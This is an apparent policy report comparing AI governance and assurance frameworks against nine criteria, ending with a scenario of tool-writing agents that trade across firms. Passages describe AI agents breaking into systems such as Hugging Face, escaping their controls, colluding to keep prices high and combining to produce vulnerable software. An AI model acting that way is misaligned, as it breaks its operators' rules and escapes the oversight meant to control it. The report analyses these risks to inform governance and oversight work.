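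Legitimacy is the hardest of these criteria to judge from a text. The Forum's rules for its Standards Board have some good features. Anyone may propose a change to the standards, working groups must answer substantive comments in writing, and members must disclose conflicts of interest and stand aside. The Forum itself has no vote. But three of the 17 proposed members are co-founders of the Forum, including the chair, who breaks ties. None of the 17 is listed as working for a Chinese institution or a frontier developer, although the standards would matter a great deal to both. Leaving out developers protects the board from capture, but it also means that they have had no part in standards they are free to ignore.

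The nine answers should not be combined into a score, because strengths would hide fatal weaknesses, as they can in the AIWS rating. Testable requirements are essential, since without them nobody can tell whether a system has passed. It is also essential that the assessor can afford to give a client a failing result. The importance of the other criteria depends on the purpose. For example, coverage of groups of agents matters to a marketplace operator but not to a hospital buying a single program to read invoices.

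The list also reflects a choice to favour checking over other aims. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would add evidence of benefit, and the Forum might add access for poorer countries. Someone who cares about either could reasonably add it, provided they do so before finding out which framework it helps.

### A good text and good practice

A framework can do well on the middle column and badly on the last. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores have this limitation. xAI promised in its safety policy to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. SaferAI's criteria also give credit for a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could get a good mark for promising outside audits and then hire auditors who know very little. The opposite can also happen, when a company takes more care internally than it describes in public.

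The Index comes closer to practice, but it still relies mostly on public evidence. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume companies' official reports are true and can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. A hospital whose purchasing agent runs on a model from a C+ company could learn a little about the developer's habits from the grade, but almost nothing about the agent.

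Evidence that a framework works is the scarcest of all. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But a company can raise its score by rewriting its policy, and they acknowledge that ratings may encourage promises made mainly for show. To find out whether a rating improves safety, researchers would have to compare it with results that the company can't change by rewriting its policy, such as the faults an outside team finds in its systems. The Gujarat trial did this for pollution, using independent measurements and random assignment.

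No comparable trial exists for AI assurance, and the measurements are in dispute. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. For now, a buyer should treat "evidence that it works" as unanswered for every framework that covers frontier models, and ask whether there is at least a plan to collect some.

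### When the criteria conflict

**Openness and access to secrets.** Anyone can repeat SaferAI's work because all its evidence is public, but SaferAI sees only what companies choose to publish. An auditor with inside access, like METR at Anthropic, sees more but can publish less of what it sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full audit report to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Board members and executives have reasons to keep bad news quiet, so a framework should always name at least one person outside the company who will read the full report.

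Tests pose a similar problem, because outsiders can't judge a secret test, but a developer can train its model to pass a published one. Exam boards deal with this by publishing the syllabus and old papers but not the next paper. A certifier of AI purchasing agents could do the same and release each quarter's test orders after the quarter ends. This would be a bad idea for tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because the old questions and answers could be dangerous.

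**A framework should contain clear promises and penalties for breaking them.** Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues think such fines may bring practice closer to promises. The fines may also lead companies to promise less, since a company can't violate a statement like "we may consider pausing". Rule-makers can address this by specifying what a policy must contain, as the EU's code of practice does, so that a vague policy does not comply.

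**Changes to the criteria.** SaferAI keeps its method fixed to track companies over time. The Future of Life Institute keeps most of its indicators but added two in 2026, on serious incidents and military use, which are hard to leave out of a current account of AI's harms. New indicators make it harder to tell whether a company's score changed because of the company or because of the test. Publishing one edition's results both with and without the new indicators would solve most of this problem.

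**Strictness and honesty of commitments.** In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its safety policy with weaker commitments to pause. The Index recommends that the company reverse the change. GovAI, the research institute that also published the 2024 rubric, is less critical in its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It concludes that, on balance, companies should be honest about their constraints rather than keep commitments they won't follow, though it worries that others will use the change as an excuse.

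GovAI's argument can be right even if the old policy was better as written. Suppose a strict rule would prevent 50 of 100 dangerous releases if a company always followed it, but the company follows it only 20% of the time. The rule then prevents 10. A weaker rule that would prevent 20 if always followed, and that the company follows 90% of the time, prevents 18. A rubric that grades only the wording would still give the strict rule a higher score. However, a strict public promise gives employees, journalists and regulators a standard to hold the company to, which may make it more likely to comply. Assessors should therefore report separately how much a commitment would achieve if followed and how likely the company is to follow it.

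## How the frameworks compare with other AI governance standards

The Boston Global Forum compared AIWS with four official standards, but mostly on features of AIWS. The nine criteria for assessing a framework allow a fairer comparison. That comparison has to start with what the official texts require in December 2026. Of these texts, only the EU AI Act has the force of law, and lawmakers changed its timetable in July.

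### What the EU AI Act requires now

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to how people use them, and general-purpose models according to what they can do. It bans nine practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, includes hiring software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery in this category. An AI agent that buys gloves for a hospital isn't on the list, so most of the rules for systems don't apply to it. The dates below follow the Commission's timeline.

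| Rules | Date they apply | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | National authorities or the AI Office |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office |
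| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | National authorities or the AI Office |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Usually the provider itself, under national supervision |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Usually an independent body |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national arrangements for assessing conformity. The standards matter because a company that follows a **harmonised standard**, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The first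 harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

Even after the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, most providers of hiring or credit-scoring software will assess for themselves whether their systems comply. Outside assessment is mainly required for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need an independent body's approval. A high-risk classification therefore doesn't mean that an outsider has checked the system.

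The European Commission's AI Office directly supervises the providers of general-purpose models, which have no conformity certificate. Since August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher limit applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, far more than California can impose for violating a safety framework.

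The Office has begun to use its powers, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Since then, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, how these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

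An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, warns that providers' most demanding duties rely on self-reporting, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. National enforcement is also behind schedule. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the deadline for telling the Commission about market surveillance contact points was August 2025, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026.

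### Self-improvement and interacting agents under EU law

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the preliminary view that the existing definitions of a system and a model are enough to cover them. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also help determine whether it poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

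Providers of these models can use the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof that a provider has obeyed the law. But on self-improvement the Code is more specific than the other official texts:

- Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, including through self-improvement or through AI that creates other AI.
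- Before release, they must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes how they have used the model to develop other models.
- The report must also outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.
- They may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

The last rule amounts to a promise to pause, but each provider decides how much risk is acceptable. The provider must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one its model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin for later gains in capability. A cautious provider and a reckless one could both meet these requirements while accepting very different levels of risk.

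Another weakness is that signatories only have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, which is a long time if METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is right. The reports are also tied to models on the market, so a developer that kept its strongest model for internal research might never have to file a Model Report on it, though it would still have to consider the model in its general safety policy.

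The Code of Practice handles ordinary changes better than AIWS, under which trivial improvements can void a rating. Under the Code, a provider must update its report if new tools, further training or more computing power materially change what a model can do. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

The Code names the right risks from groups of agents but requires little. It lists collusion and poor coordination with other AI among the tendencies a provider should consider. It also gives techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents as one of eight examples of safety measures, so a signatory can choose others. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* incorrectly says the Code requires these techniques.

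Nugteren, a policy fellow at the research institute Mila who works for Microsoft, argues that testing one model's tendencies can't reveal behaviour that appears only when models interact. Nugteren's brief cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, and in under 3% when either worked alone. The experiment concerned people who deliberately combine safe models for misuse, so it is evidence that models can do more together than alone, but it doesn't show how often groups of models fail by accident.

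Monitoring after release has the same limitation, because each provider sees only its own part of an interaction. Model providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. An authority could therefore receive an accurate report and still not learn how the agents caused harm together. Finding the agent at fault is difficult even with complete records. In one study that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time and the step where it went wrong only 14.2% of the time.

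Some of this may improve. Draft guidelines from May 2026 treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a company couldn't avoid the hiring rules by dividing the work among five agents. But they don't cover separately controlled agents that merely affect one another. The July amendment also revised the rules on monitoring after sale, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

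### NIST, Singapore and UNESCO

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that uses an AI agent to order supplies would make someone responsible for the agent (govern), work out whom a wrong order could harm (map), track the agent's errors (measure), and decide how to reduce them and when to switch the agent off (manage). The framework doesn't set a maximum error rate, and NIST doesn't certify that anyone follows it. The framework also has no specific rules for AI that improves itself or for agents with different owners.

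In 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage secure agents that can work with one another. Its early work includes agent identity, which *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) discusses. The post is the second in a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they are allowed to do. Identity standards would help firms verify each other's agents, but would not help with group failures like the glove shortage.

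NIST, NSA and CISA published a more detailed text in October, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors, notifying the government, and checking containment before agents resume work. The guidance covers incidents that involve several agents, and systems made of many sub-agents.

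But its definition of a "control incident" covers only significant actions that an agent takes without anyone's instruction and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition. The glove shortage doesn't, because every agent followed its owner's rules. An order that an attacker induced with a hidden instruction doesn't fit either, because the definition excludes actions directed by an adversary.

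Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. As Nugteren notes, the framework recognises that interacting agents can create risks for the whole system and that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others.

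Singapore's advice on limiting an agent's access is practical for most businesses. A list of approved tools works less well for agents that write their own tools, because the organisation can't review those in advance. It would have to restrict what any tool can reach, such as files, bank accounts and outside networks. The framework also has limited use for recursive self-improvement, which happens mostly at AI developers rather than at the companies that rent their agents.

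UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021, mainly addresses governments. It covers more topics than the other texts, including education and the environment. Its statement that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI is close to the Forum's Human-in-Command doctrine. But the Recommendation has no tests for self-improvement or groups of agents, and a company can't be certified against it. Its influence depends on governments turning it into laws or procurement rules.

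### The comparison

The table rates only what the texts provide. "Yes" means a provision is specific enough for an outsider to tell whether people are following it. "Partly" means the text raises the matter but leaves out important details or cases. For consequences, "yes" requires a penalty that a company can't escape by leaving the scheme.

| Instrument | Scope | Testable requirements | Independent assessor | Depth of access | Validity after change | Groups of agents | Consequences | Legitimacy | Evidence that it works |
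|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | General-purpose models, high-risk uses | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| NIST framework and agent work | Any AI system | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Use of agents by organisations | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
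| UNESCO Recommendation | National policy | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AIWS Trust Standards | Single systems, with extra rules for advanced ones | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| AIUC-1 | Single agents | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
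| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Whole frontier developers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Developers' own frameworks | Dangerous capabilities of their models | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |

AIWS gets "partly" on every criterion, whereas it gets full credit on every dimension of the Forum's own table. The Forum has considered more of these problems than most rule-makers, but hasn't settled any of them in enough detail. AIWS has the strictest rule of all on validity after change, but gets only "partly" there because that rule conflicts with others in version 1.2.

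The EU's row looks strongest partly because it combines two instruments: the Act, which sets the penalties, and the Code, which provides most of the detail on frontier models. A provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta as of January 2026, must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way. The EU's rating for the assessor is "partly" because most high-risk providers assess themselves and model providers choose their own outside evaluators, although the AI Office's independence from the companies it supervises could justify a "yes".

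Legitimacy is also open to dispute. Elected legislators approved the EU's rules, but people in Kenya or Brazil, who may use the same models, had no vote in choosing those legislators. UNESCO represents far more countries, some with unelected governments. Someone who cares most about global representation could reasonably rank UNESCO above the EU.

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 rate highest on testable requirements, though neither tests whether a frontier model is safe. Developers' frameworks are rated "partly" on consequences only because states such as California can penalize large developers for breaking them.

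The three instruments rated "partly" for evidence include some plan for their own evaluation. The EU must review the Act periodically, the Forum has set targets for its pilots, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for reports on how often auditors agree. None of the three has yet been shown to make AI safer. No instrument is rated "yes" for groups of agents, a gap that matters most for products that let agents trade.

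### A platform whose agents write tools and trade

Suppose a Californian frontier developer has signed both the White House Accord and the EU Code. It releases an agent platform in Europe, the United States and Singapore. Customers rent agents that run on the developer's newest model, which counts as a systemic-risk model under EU law. When an agent lacks a tool, it writes one and keeps it for later. Agents trade for customers, mostly with agents from other firms. A hospital group uses its agents to buy gloves, and a recruitment agency uses them to rank job applicants.

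| Instrument | Does it apply? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | A Model Report before release, risk controls, and reports of serious incidents |
| EU transparency rules | Yes | Agents must tell people that they are AI |
| EU high-risk rules | To the recruitment use, from December 2027 | Risk management, human oversight and a conformity assessment |
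| Developer's own framework | Yes; California requires one | Tests against the developer's thresholds |
| White House Accord | By voluntary commitment | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
| NIST's and Singapore's guidance | Voluntary | Monitoring, limited access and a way to shut agents down |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Not directly | Nothing from the company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | If the developer seeks a certificate | Procedures for assessing and handling risk |
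| AIUC-1 | If the developer seeks a certificate | Attacks on the agent before certification and every quarter |
| AIWS Trust Standards | If the developer seeks a rating | Evidence of control and of tested limits, plus a review of group risks |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | If the developer commissions such an audit | Access to the company at the chosen assurance level |

The hospital and the recruitment agency rent the same agents, but the hospital's use is lightly regulated, while the agency's will face the strictest rules. If the developer sold the platform only for general office work, the agency could become the legal "provider" of a high-risk system by using it for hiring. The agency would then have to document a system whose inner workings it can't see.

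According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, the Act's duty to disclose does not cover an agent that deals only with other machines, so trading agents may not have to identify themselves as AI. This spares people pointless notices, but a supplier's agent may still need confirmation that it is dealing with an AI agent and information about who is responsible for that agent.

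Tools that agents write for themselves would strain all the rules about change. If 5,000 agents each wrote one tool a week, and one tool in 1,000 materially changed what its agent could do, the developer would have about five reasons a week to update its Code of Practice report. To find those five tools, it might use software that catches 90% of material changes and wrongly flags 1% of the other tools. That software would raise about 54 alarms a week, of which only four or five would be correct. People could review that many, but the software would still miss a material change about every two weeks.

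The developer could describe the tool-writing ability in its first report and state what no tool may do, such as open a new network connection. A tool within those limits wouldn't need a new report unless it materially changed the risk. An AIUC-1 tester could try to make the agents write prohibited tools. But under the strictest AIWS rule, the agents would probably change too often for the platform to get a rating.

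Even if the developer followed every instrument in the table, three risks would remain largely uncovered. One is harm that agents cause together even though each obeys its rules. The developer might test its own agents together, but nobody has to test them with other firms' agents and act on the results. Nugteren suggests that competition law is better suited to cartel-like behaviour. It can punish companies that agree on prices, but agents may learn to keep prices high without an agreement.

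There is also no instrument that requires anyone to track faulty tools as they spread between firms. If a hospital's agent writes a tool for converting currencies and passes it to suppliers' agents, an error could end up in hundreds of companies' software, with no publisher to issue a correction. Other EU laws offer limited help. According to Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the revised Product Liability Directive brings strict liability for defective AI systems from late 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury or damage to their private property, but a hospital can't claim for overpaying a supplier.

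Finally, no rule requires anyone to be able to halt trading across firms. In the 2010 Flash Crash, interacting trading programs temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, though no single program malfunctioned. Stock exchanges now suspend trading after sharp falls. The developer can switch off its own agents and the AI Office can order a model off the market, but neither can quickly stop a failure among agents from ten providers. A requirement that large marketplaces be able to suspend trading would be easier to enforce than a requirement to predict every failure.

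### Where the instruments help and hinder one another

A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reuse much of its evidence for the EU's high-risk rules, which require similar records of risks and responsibilities. But the certificate doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance, which only harmonised standards provide. The Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

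A thorough outside audit could count towards both the Code of Practice and the White House Accord, provided the auditor tested the risks the Code specifies. Signatories to the Code must normally involve independent evaluators and send the available reports to the AI Office. Using one audit for both would save money, but if the auditor missed a hidden capability, the AI Office and the company's board could both rely on the same mistake.

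Buyers face a similar danger when they add up credentials, because one may rest on another. Suppose an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate triples the odds that a vendor is careful, and an AIWS assessor then gives the vendor high marks solely because of that certificate. A hospital that treats the two as independent evidence of equal strength will multiply the odds by nine, when it should only triple them because the rating added no new evidence. An AIWS rating should therefore state which marks rest on other certificates and which rest on new tests.

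The instruments duplicate the most work in incident reporting. If an agent on the platform broke into a supplier's computers, the developer might have to inform the AI Office, and the American guidance calls for notifying the US government and the supplier. If the agent had been ranking job applicants, a national authority might need a report as well. Each report would use its own definitions. An agent's escape from its controls is a control incident under the American guidance even if it harms no one, but it may be only a "near miss" under the EU Code. Harm caused by an agent following a bad instruction could be a serious incident in Europe without being a control incident in America.

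A shared record with the agents' identities and a common timeline would save companies work and help investigators see the whole interaction. Authorities could still apply their own definitions to it. 高 reports that people can now send complaints to the AI Office about matters it oversees, so outsiders could also contribute evidence. This partly meets Nugteren's call to give researchers and users a way to report failures that no single provider can see.

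Some conflicts between frameworks are harder to resolve by improving reporting forms. The Code entitles the EU's AI Office to unredacted Model Reports, except where national-security law requires redactions. If the United States classified details of a model's cyber capabilities, the developer could give European regulators an incomplete report without breaking the Code. The EU could still keep the model off its market, but it would have to decide without the evidence it most needed. An agreement that let a few European evaluators with security clearances see the full report would help more than another standard.
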